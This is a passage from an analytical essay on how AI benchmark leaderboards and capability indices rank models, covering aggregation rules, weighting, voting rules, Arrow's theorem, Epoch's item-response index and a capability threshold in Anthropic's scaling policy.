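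Revisions to an index also make it hard to track a lead over time. Globaia, which maintains a public chart of AI progress, stopped using the Artificial Analysis index in November because version 5 rescored only the newest models. It switched to Epoch's index, whose past scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new data.

### From the benchmark lottery to larger comparisons

Researchers knew about this problem before chatbots became popular. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) used existing results from well-known collections of tasks in language, vision and other areas to re-rank methods on different subsets of those tasks. The order often changed considerably. They used the word "lottery" because a method's reputation can depend on whether it happens to suit the benchmarks that are popular when it appears.

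In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on three benchmarks as judges, which decide which of two answers is better. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the models' decisions agreed with the answers that each benchmark treats as correct. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Eleven of the 21 models moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks. Norman and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.6 did too, but their table puts it fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind third place.

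Some pairs of benchmarks agreed much better than others. The scores in the table give a Kendall's tau of 0.73 between JudgeBench and RewardBench but only 0.37 between JudgeBench and MT-Bench, so those last two order nearly a third of the pairs of models differently. One likely reason is that MT-Bench uses people's preferences as the standard, while JudgeBench uses objective correctness. The models also scored close together on MT-Bench. Their kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511, with an average gap between neighbours of less than 0.01, so small differences in agreement could move a model several places.

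These results are also relevant to ordinary leaderboards, many of which use models as judges. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models from different companies to judge AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted test in version 4.3 of its index. The panel is meant to reduce bias, but a different panel could still produce a somewhat different order.

### An experiment on near ties

Changing a benchmark may reverse the order of models with similar scores while leaving most of the ranking unchanged. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this using individual answers from open models on five older benchmarks. The models came from five families, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and each benchmark's ranking included between 204 and 673 models.

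The experiment uses an idea from educational testing called differential item functioning, or DIF. A question shows DIF if people from two groups who have the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Here the groups are model families. Zheng and Yang write the probability that model *m* from family *f* answers question *i* correctly as

P = σ(*ηᵢₘ* + *bᵢ* + *δᵢf*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. *ηᵢₘ* is the model's estimated ability on that kind of question, *bᵢ* is how easy the question is, and *δᵢf* is any remaining advantage the model's family has on that question. For each question, the researchers measured the gap in this advantage between the most and least favoured families. They then ranked the models again using only the half of the questions with the smallest gaps.

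A simple selection of this kind could have changed the balance of subjects or made the test easier. Zheng and Yang avoided this by grouping questions of the same subject and similar difficulty, keeping half of each group, and adjusting the weights so that each group counted as much as before. They also split the accounts that had published the models in half, chose questions using models from one half and ranked models from the other, then swapped them. A model's own answers therefore did not influence the questions used to rank it.

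Halving the number of questions in a benchmark will by chance reverse the order of some pairs of models with close scores. To measure how many, Zheng and Yang made 1,000 random versions of each shortened benchmark. Each version had the same weights and the same number of questions from each group as the selected version, but the questions within each group were chosen at random. If the selected questions reverse more pairs than the random ones do, the loss of questions can't be the whole explanation.

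The overall order was very stable. Kendall's tau between the full and selected versions was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed places. The table shows the results for near ties, which Zheng and Yang defined as pairs from different families with scores at most one percentage point apart.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by selected questions | Reversed by random questions (median) |
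|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the new order were unrelated to the old one, half of the pairs would change places. On MMLU-Pro, close to half did, so a lead of under one point on the full benchmark was almost no help in predicting which model would lead on the selected questions. On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random versions reversed as many near ties as the selected version did.

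WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, is the exception. The selected questions reversed about a third of its near ties, but so did a random half of the questions. Its near ties were fragile, probably because it has few questions, so this result doesn't make WinoGrande a more reliable way to separate close models.

Family differences explain only part of the effect on the other four benchmarks. Nearly tied models from the same family also swapped order about 10 percentage points more often with the selected questions than with random ones. For models from different families, this gap was 7 to 18 points larger. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, so the selection didn't simply favor Llama or Gemma.

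The selected questions are not necessarily fairer, because a family may do unusually well on a question through a real skill that the ability estimate missed. Zheng and Yang avoid calling such questions unfair. The experiment is best read as a stress test of how much a deliberate but reasonable change of questions can change the ranking, even when the subjects and difficulty stay the same. The September revision of the Artificial Analysis index was a much larger change. It's less clear how far the percentages apply to the leading commercial models, which weren't in the study and take newer tests with far fewer tasks.

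### Why stable rankings can have unstable leaders

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single common factor, often interpreted as general capability, explains much of the variation between models. A large model from 2026 will beat a small one from 2023 on nearly any reasonable set of tasks. But even a very strong common factor can be of little use in ranking two models that are close together.

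A simple model shows why. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark is the sum of a general part, which is the same on every benchmark, and a specific part, which reflects how well the model suits that benchmark. The gap between models A and B is then

gap = (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ) + (*u*ₐ − *u*ᵦ)

where *g* is the general part and *u* is the specific part. If A has the higher general part, B can come out ahead only when its specific advantage is larger than A's general one.

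Suppose scores across all models have a standard deviation of 10 points and the general part explains 80% of their variance. The specific part then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points, and the difference between two models' specific parts has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If these differences are normally distributed, the weaker model's chance of coming out ahead is as follows.

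| General advantage of the stronger model | Chance that the weaker model scores higher |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 6% |
| 5 points | 21% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 1 point | 44% |

A factor that explains 80% of the variance in scores almost always predicts which of two models will score higher when they are far apart on that factor, but it barely helps when they are close. Adding more questions of the same kind would not change this, because the task-specific differences between models are real differences in ability, not sampling error. Testing the models on more kinds of tasks would help if their task-specific advantages tend to cancel out.

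The 80% figure also depends on the sample of models. Most of the general variation in this example comes from mixing weak and strong models. If we keep only leading models whose general parts have a standard deviation of 2 points, and leave the specific parts unchanged, the common factor explains 4/(4 + 20) of the variance, or about 17%. So a study of hundreds of varied models can find a dominant common factor even when the order of the top three depends mostly on the choice of tasks.

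Some of a model's benchmark-specific performance may come from preparation. Developers train their models on different material, and a model that has practised problems like those in a benchmark has an advantage over one that hasn't. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by giving 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely, and a single factor accounted for nearly all of the differences in scores.

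This is good evidence that part of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal practice and not from lasting differences in ability. Unequal practice might also explain some of the family differences Zheng and Yang found, although they didn't test that. But equal preparation would be hard to use for deciding which company leads, because an outside evaluator can't freely retrain the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google and would need suitable practice material for every benchmark.

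Testing after equal training estimates what a model could do once someone had prepared it for a task, while an ordinary test measures what it can do on release. As with harnesses, the right choice depends on the purpose of the test. Different models could lead on the two tests, so a company that promises to act when it leads would have to say which test it means.

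## How weights and aggregation rules change the order

Even if all developers accepted the same benchmarks and ran them with the same harness, and the scores had no sampling error, the ranking would still depend on how the scores were combined. Reasonable methods can put different companies first. The table shows invented scores for three models on five benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Benchmark 5 |
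|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 75 | 48 | 62 | 45 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 40 | 70 | 52 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 30 | 65 | 50 |

A is the best model on the first three benchmarks and the worst on the last two. B beats C on all five.

### Mean scores and win rates

By mean score, A leads with 60.0, followed by B with 57.6 and C with 50.0.

Some leaderboards use the mean win rate instead, which ignores the size of the gaps. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of the other models that it beats. With *n* benchmarks and *m* models,

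mean win rate = (1/*n*) × sum over benchmarks of [models beaten/(*m* − 1)]

A beats both other models on three benchmarks and neither on the other two, so its mean win rate is 0.60. B beats only C on the first three and both models on the last two, so its mean win rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5, or 0.70. C has a mean win rate of 0.20, so B now ranks first.

If the evaluator removes C from the list, A leads again by 0.60 to 0.40, because it beats B on three of the five benchmarks. C had put B ahead, with no change to A or B, because B beats C on every benchmark and A beats it on only three. Adding more models like C would raise B's win rate further. With *k* of them, A's win rate stays at 0.60 and B's is (*k* + 0.4)/(*k* + 1), which reaches 0.94 when *k* is nine.

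If each company had promised to slow down when it led, company A could cite the win rates to show that it was behind, and company B could cite the mean scores.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found the same kind of reversal on HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranked 37 models by mean win rate. The top two models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a weaker model. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common because developers often release a new model in several sizes. These models tend to share strengths, so the largest beats the smaller ones on almost every task, while a competitor beats them only on some. A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly worse copies of its best model or, if it wanted to avoid first place, by keeping its smaller models off the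 list.

### Weights

The mean score gives every benchmark the same weight, which is also a choice. Suppose the first three benchmarks have a joint weight of *w*, split equally, and the last two share the rest. A is 9 points ahead of B on average on the first three and 7.5 points behind on the last two, so its overall lead is

9*w* − 7.5(1 − *w*)

This is positive only if *w* is above 7.5/16.5, or about 0.455. Whether the designer sets *w* above that may depend on how they group the benchmarks. If the first three all test programming, for example, they might not want to count programming three times.

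| Treatment of the benchmarks | *w* | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate benchmarks | 0.60 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| Two groups with equal weight | 0.50 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| First three count as one benchmark | 0.33 | 57.1 | 59.1 |

HELM's designers sorted 40 datasets into 16 "scenarios" and gave each scenario the same weight. Perlitz and colleagues tested how much the leader depended on which scenarios were included by repeatedly drawing random sets of scenarios, allowing repeats. Pairs of models at the top changed places in 22% of the draws, compared with 14% when every dataset counted separately. Grouping can still be right if the datasets in a group measure the same skill, but in HELM, datasets from the same scenario did not rank models more similarly than datasets from different scenarios.

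Even with equal weights, a benchmark with widely spread scores has more influence on the mean than one with scores close together. Zhang and Hardt (2024) show this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by replacing some of a benchmark's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores closer together but leaves their expected order on that benchmark the same. In the invented table, randomising half the answers on the first three benchmarks would halve A's total advantage there from 27 points to 13.5. B's advantages on the other two total 15 points, so B would have the higher mean, although A would still be ahead on the first three.

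Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, argue that equal weighting implicitly treats every test question as equally valuable. They model a designer who chooses the weights knowing that developers will put more effort into whatever raises their scores. In the simplest case, with one question, the best weight is

value to society × *x*/(*x* + *rs*)

Here *x* is larger when the question is easier to improve on, *s* is the random variation in results, and *r* is the developer's aversion to risk. The weight equals the question's value when there is no random variation, and half that value when *rs* equals *x*.

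The formula makes the value judgement explicit, but someone still has to supply it. Haupt and colleagues based theirs on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with, and the mathematics benchmarks did poorly by that standard. A safety commitment would need a different standard, perhaps one that gave most of the weight to hacking and biology. In the model, developers want high scores, but a company that has to slow down when it leads may want a lower one.

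### Rescaling and the geometric mean

When benchmarks use different units, designers often rescale the results before averaging them, and the choice of reference system can determine which system ranks first. Suppose system X takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 seconds on another, while system Y takes 10 and 100 seconds. The table divides each time by the reference system's time, so lower is better.

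| System | Reference | Program 1 | Program 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | X | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 | 1 |
| X | Y | 0.1 | 10 | 5.05 | 1 |
| Y | Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary mean makes system X look about five times faster when X is the reference, and system Y about five times faster when Y is. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root, gives a tie in both cases. Changing the reference multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same amount, so the order stays the same. For this reason, Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean for normalised benchmark results in 1986.

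The geometric mean gives equal ratios equal weight. X is ten times faster on the first program, which saves 9 seconds, and Y is ten times faster on the second, which saves 900. X and Y therefore have the same geometric mean, but someone who runs each program once would wait 1,001 seconds with X and 110 with Y.

A ranking of test scores by geometric mean can also depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Suppose one model scores 98% and 50% on two benchmarks and another scores 96% and 52%. Both have an arithmetic mean of 74%. The geometric mean of the scores is higher for the second model (70.7% against 70.0%), but the geometric mean of the error rates is lower, and therefore better, for the first (10.0% against 13.9%). The first model has half the second's error rate on the easier benchmark, and whether that matters more than the second's two-point lead on the harder one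 depends on the purpose of the ranking.

Another method rescales each benchmark so that the best listed model gets 100 and the worst gets 0. On the invented table, B then scores 72.1, A 60.0 and C 21.8. But removing C changes the scale, and A then leads B by 60 to 40. Fixed end points, such as the score from random guessing and the score of a human expert, would prevent this reversal.

### Arrow's theorem

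The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has to give up something desirable. He was writing about voters and candidates, but Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to leaderboards by treating each benchmark as a voter that ranks the models. With at least three models, no aggregation rule that uses only these rankings can meet all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings on the benchmarks.
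- Consistent order: if the rule places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
- Pareto efficiency: if A is above B on every benchmark, A is above B overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no benchmark decides the overall order of every pair of models regardless of the other benchmarks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders those two models, and the position of C makes no difference.

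Majority rule, which places A above B if A wins on more benchmarks, meets the last condition but can fail to give a consistent order. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a real example in HELM's formal logic results. They compared three models on accuracy, response time and output length, treating faster and shorter answers as better.

| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
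|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so majority rule doesn't produce a leader.

Win rates always give a consistent order, possibly with ties, but they break the independence condition, which is why C could change the order of A and B in the invented table. Gordienko and colleagues found this effect in practice. They ranked the 15 most accurate models on a world history test by their average rank for accuracy, time and length, which gives the same order as the win rate. Claude 3 Opus was third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell to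 fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

Averaging scores avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order, and adding C leaves the averages of A and B unchanged. But averaging works only if points on different benchmarks are comparable. In the invented table, A's 10-point advantage on benchmark 1 has to be worth more than B's 8-point advantage on benchmark 4. Zhang and Hardt note that even when the scales look alike, improvements may be much easier to make on one benchmark than on another, and averaging counts them equally.

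Units can be arbitrary too. An index could use the -100 to +100 scale of the Artificial Analysis recall test directly or convert it to a scale from 0 to 100. Converting it would halve the test's influence. Averaging is still a reasonable method, but a company that relies on it should be able to justify how much a point on one benchmark counts relative to a point on another.

### Voting rules

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes eight voting rules as alternatives to averaging. The table applies them to the invented scores. The Borda rule gives the same order as the mean win rate.

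| Rule | What it rewards | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places only | A, by 3 to 2 |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third | A, by 3.67 to 3.50 |
| Borda | 2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third | B, by 7 to 6 |
| Threshold | Fewest last places | B, which is never last |
| Baldwin | Surviving as the model with the lowest Borda score is repeatedly removed | A |
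| Condorcet | Beating every other model by majority | A |
| Copeland | Majority wins minus majority losses | A |
| Minimax | Having the smallest worst defeat | A, which has no defeats |

The rules give different rankings because they reward consistency differently. Plurality gives B no credit for coming second on three benchmarks, while the threshold rule penalises A for coming last on two. If C is removed, all eight rules rank A first.

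Rofin and colleagues applied five of these rules to two older language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. All five produced the same leader as the mean score on GLUE, but Copeland, plurality and Dowdall produced a different one on SuperGLUE. Some rules also raised the human baseline on GLUE by as many as 13 places relative to AI systems. It ranked second under plurality and Dowdall because people had the best scores on several tasks.

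The paper reports that the full rankings differed much more, but some of those figures are hard to believe. On GLUE, which had 30 entries, Borda and the mean score placed the same systems in the top seven and the same systems in the bottom seven, which guarantees a Kendall's tau of at least 0.26. The reported tau of 0.41 would mean that the two rules reversed nearly four-fifths of the remaining pairs, far more than expected by chance. The results about leaders are better evidence than the reported taus.

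Rofin and colleagues also measured how often irrelevant systems changed the order. They started with two random systems, added others one at a time and counted the additions that changed the ranking. The table gives the averages over 50 runs.

| Rule | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
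| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

Copeland and minimax look like good compromises for someone who doubts that points are comparable, though minimax often fails to separate systems. It tied 21 of the 30 GLUE entries with at least one other entry, so a commitment that used it would need a rule for ties.

### Diversity and stability

A benchmark suite made of five copies of the same test would give the same order under almost any weights, but it would measure only one skill. Zhang and Hardt studied whether existing suites manage to be both varied and stable. They measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

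diversity = 1 − 12*S*/(*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

A model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all *n* tasks, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same order and close to 1 if the orders are random. In the invented table, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, so *S* is 14 and diversity is 0.72.

The researchers then looked for the largest change in rank they could cause without changing the models' relative performance on any task. For the seven suites that average scores, they added random labels. For the eleven that use win rates, they ranked the top 20% of models and then added weaker ones. The more diverse suites were more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and no suite did better than a simple mixture of a perfectly stable benchmark and a random one.

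If model A beats model B on every task, any sensible rule ranks A higher. Weights and rules can change their order only when each model does better on some tasks, and then some trade-off is unavoidable. The results describe the worst changes the researchers could find, so ordinary revisions to a leaderboard may affect the order much less. But a company that wants a favourable ranking has a reason to look for those changes too.

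### When majority rule gives a consistent order

One of the conditions in Arrow's theorem is that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. Real benchmarks produce only some of these combinations, and Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that allow majority rule to meet all the other conditions. Two of these patterns require an odd number of rankings.

In a single-peaked pattern, the models can be arranged along a line so that each benchmark ranks models lower the further they are from its top model in either direction. With three models, this means that one of them is never last. B is never last in the invented table, so majority rule gives the consistent order A, B, C. In the formal logic example, each model is last once, which makes a cycle possible.

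Under the second pattern, group separability, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every benchmark ranks one group entirely above or below the other. Under the third, any two benchmarks disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in HELM's results for 57 subjects, using many combinations of models and measures. Majority rule gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure depended heavily on which measures they combined. It was 100% with three measures of accuracy, but 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

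The 94% figure probably overstates how well majority rule would work on a varied leaderboard, because four of the six measures were slightly different ways of checking whether an answer was correct, and most of the model sets contained only three to five models. When the researchers searched for cycles among accuracy and efficiency measures, they found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, a commitment about capability could leave out speed and length, and the strong common factor in benchmark scores should make cycles less likely among the remaining measures.

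A lead clause also needs only a leader, not a complete order. If majority rule gives an inconsistent order, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The researchers tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection used to compare machine-learning methods. Majority rule gave a consistent order on 40 and an overall winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, it narrowed the full set to a shortlist. A commitment could treat every company with a model on the shortlist as a leader, so a cycle would not release them all.

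### A ranking that survived reweighting

Some rankings are stable. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial tasks that required finding and using data with software tools. They scored the models on nine measures, including choice of tools, efficiency, use of information and correctness of the final answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 0.788, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 0.750 and GPT-5.4 with 0.737.

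Cao and colleagues removed each measure in turn, gave groups of measures equal weight in two ways, and replaced the mean with the median. The same three models ranked highest every time. Kendall's tau with the original order never fell below 0.974, which for 13 models means at most one pair changed places. The fourth model was almost 0.05 points behind the third, so small changes in weights could not easily move it into the top three.

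The scores also show why Opus's first place was secure. Opus scored at least as high as Sonnet on all nine measures, so no set of weights could put Sonnet ahead. It also beat GPT-5.4 on seven measures, but GPT-5.4 was better at avoiding unnecessary steps and at giving a factually correct final answer. GPT-5.4 would lead if those two measures equally split more than about 59% of the total weight and the other seven split the rest. None of the tests in *FinTrace* gave the two measures that much weight, but a user who cared only about correct answers would put all the weight on the final answer.

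Second place was less secure. Sonnet stayed ahead of GPT-5.4 under every reweighting that Cao and colleagues tried, but when they used DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, GPT-5.4 led by 0.734 to 0.731.

### The dispute over rank reversal in decision analysis

Decision researchers were arguing about rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process long before language models existed. Thomas Saaty developed this method for choosing between options on several criteria. Its original form rescales the options' scores on each criterion so that they add up to 1. In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding an exact copy of one option could change which of the original options came first, because the copy changed the scale on each criterion while the criteria's weights stayed the same.

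Saaty and Luis Vargas replied that a reversal can be legitimate, because a copy makes the original less rare and rarity can be part of an option's value. James Dyer argued in 1990 that the method's rankings were arbitrary, because people chose the weights without considering the scales those weights would multiply. His objection also applies to leaderboards that rescale each benchmark by the best and worst models on the list, since a weight of 20% means little until the designer says what range of scores it covers.

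Rarity is much less relevant to comparing the capabilities of models A and B than to buying a painting, because whether A is more capable than B does not depend on whether anyone has released model C.

A better argument for letting C affect the comparison is that its scores may help show how hard points are to gain on each benchmark. In the invented table, C scores far below A and B on the first three benchmarks but close to them on the last two. This might suggest that points are harder to gain on the last two, which would make B's advantages there more impressive than they look. But one weak model is poor evidence for that. A designer who wants to use this information could estimate the spread of scores from a large, fixed group of models and keep the resulting scale when new models appear. The choice of group would still affect the ranking, but a company could no longer change the leader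 by adding or withdrawing a weak model.

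## Capability indices that estimate one ability from many benchmarks

Averages and voting rules work best when every model has taken every test, but this is rare. Developers stop using tests on which their models score close to 100%, and evaluators seldom run old models on new tests. Epoch AI's index gets around these gaps by estimating one capability score for each model from whatever results exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains the method. Anthropic has since built its own version, which it uses to help judge whether its models have crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

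### Comparing models that took different tests

The method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark somewhat like a single question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

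score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a slightly better model can then solve many more of them.

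Suppose four models have these results on two benchmarks:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 12% |
| Q | 88% | 50% |
| X | 80% | Not tested |
| Y | Not tested | 40% |

Models X and Y were tested on different benchmarks, but they can be compared because P and Q were tested on both. The scale first needs a fixed point, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and it also needs a fixed unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and the easy benchmark can serve the same purpose here.

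Rearranging the formula gives *α*(*C* − *D*) = ln(score/(1 − score)). On the easy benchmark, this equals the model's capability, which is 1.0 for P, 2.0 for Q and 1.4 for X. Q scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2.0. P's capability is one unit below this difficulty, and its score of 12% makes the right-hand side about −2, so the slope *α* is 2. Y's score of 40% makes it about −0.4, and dividing by the slope puts Y 0.2 units below the difficulty, at 1.8.

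Y therefore ranks above X, although X's published score is twice as high. The formula predicts that Y would score 86% on the easy benchmark and X would score 23% on the hard one.

This example has six scores and six unknowns, so the curve fits perfectly and we can't tell whether it is the right one. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 unknowns from 1,324 scores by minimising the squared prediction errors. The scores covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. The fitted curve accounted for 86% of the variance in the scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That error is small enough to separate generations of models, but often too large to separate the leading models from each other.

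### Weights that nobody chose

The curve also deals with tests that have become too easy. With a slope of 1, an extra 0.1 units of capability adds about 2.5 points to a score of 50% but only 0.5 points to a score of 95%. A benchmark near its ceiling therefore has little influence on a strong model's estimated capability. In a least-squares fit, this influence is roughly proportional to

(*α* × score × (1 − score))²

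If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which the model scores 50% counts about 28 times as much as one on which it scores 95%.

The index still has weights, although no designer sets them directly. They depend on which benchmarks the index includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers would not change. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

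Many of the scores are hard to compare because they came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Where a model had several scores from different settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which favours models that people have tested in more ways.

Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the research and employs two of the authors. Epoch's researchers published the code, so others can check the calculations.

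### One number for many abilities

The formula assumes that a single number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they made the assumption for simplicity. Some of the formula's prediction errors have a clear pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

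Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found that two numbers explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics. An index with one number per model omits Claudiness, whose effect on a model's position depends on the mix of benchmarks. This would explain why Fable 5.1 and Astra changed places on the software engineering version of Epoch's index.

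Other models' scores can also reverse the order of X and Y. Suppose P and Q had been trained specifically for the hard benchmark and scored 27% and 73% on it. Its estimated difficulty would fall to 1.5, and Y's estimated capability would fall from 1.8 to 1.3, just below X's 1.4, even though neither X nor Y had changed. Win rates have the same weakness, but the index is better protected in practice because many models have usually been tested on both benchmarks, and two of them can't move the estimate this far.

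### Changes between editions

Past scores on Epoch's index shift because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Many of these shifts leave the ranking unchanged, such as when every score rises by two points or the scale stretches evenly. The ranking can change only when new results move some models relative to others, as in the example of P and Q. An uneven shift of a few points could have reversed Astra's narrow lead over Fable 5.1.

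Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the data. Choosing a different benchmark as the fixed point made very little difference. They also removed benchmarks at random 100 times and calculated the yearly progress of the best models each time. The median was 0.54 units a year, close to the original estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

This is good evidence about the trend, but the leading model could change even if the trend is stable. In the ranking, GPT-5 led with 2.65, and o3 and Grok 4 tied for second with 2.51. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

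Preparing models for particular benchmarks could matter for differences this small. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities to be 0.12 units higher on average when they used benchmarks that major developers report than when they used benchmarks that developers don't report. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it wouldn't change the ranking as long as it was the same for every developer, but if one developer's models gained 0.12 units more than another's, that would equal most of the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.

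### A threshold based on the rate of progress

Companies can also use an index to measure how fast their own models are improving. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for AI systems that automate research and development, and there are two ways to cross it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

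- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this rate with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
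- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic calls a model that crosses this threshold "highly capable", and its lead clause applies only to such models.

The policy doesn't specify which index or benchmarks should measure aggregate capabilities. This choice matters more for measuring the rate of progress than for ranking models. Suppose a company's best models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4 in successive years. The yearly gain doubles from 1 to 2. If the index used the natural logarithms of these numbers, the scores would be 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and progress would be steady. Both scales put the models in the same order, but the company crosses the threshold only on the first.

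Anthropic gives an example that narrows the choice of how to measure progress. If progress was normally equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale each year, double the rate would be 81-fold, not 18-fold. This measures progress on a logarithmic scale of computing power and efficiency. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so the index is a reasonable match for this definition. However, the index's scale depends on the curve assumed to link capability to benchmark scores. A straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data do not show which scale is right.

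### The revisions of April and July 2026

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice. According to the policy's changelog, the April revision, which Anthropic described as mostly a clarification, changed how the company defines the threshold in practice to better match its original intention. The July revision changed two of the three conditions.

| Condition | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
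| What the rate must be double | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate seen without them |
| Further acceleration if the trend continues | Possible | Likely |

Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. It still rises by 10 points a year now that AI does a large share of the work, but would rise by only 4 without AI. Under the April wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), this meets the first condition because 10 points is more than double the 4 expected without AI. Under the July wording, the index would have to rise by 20 points a year.

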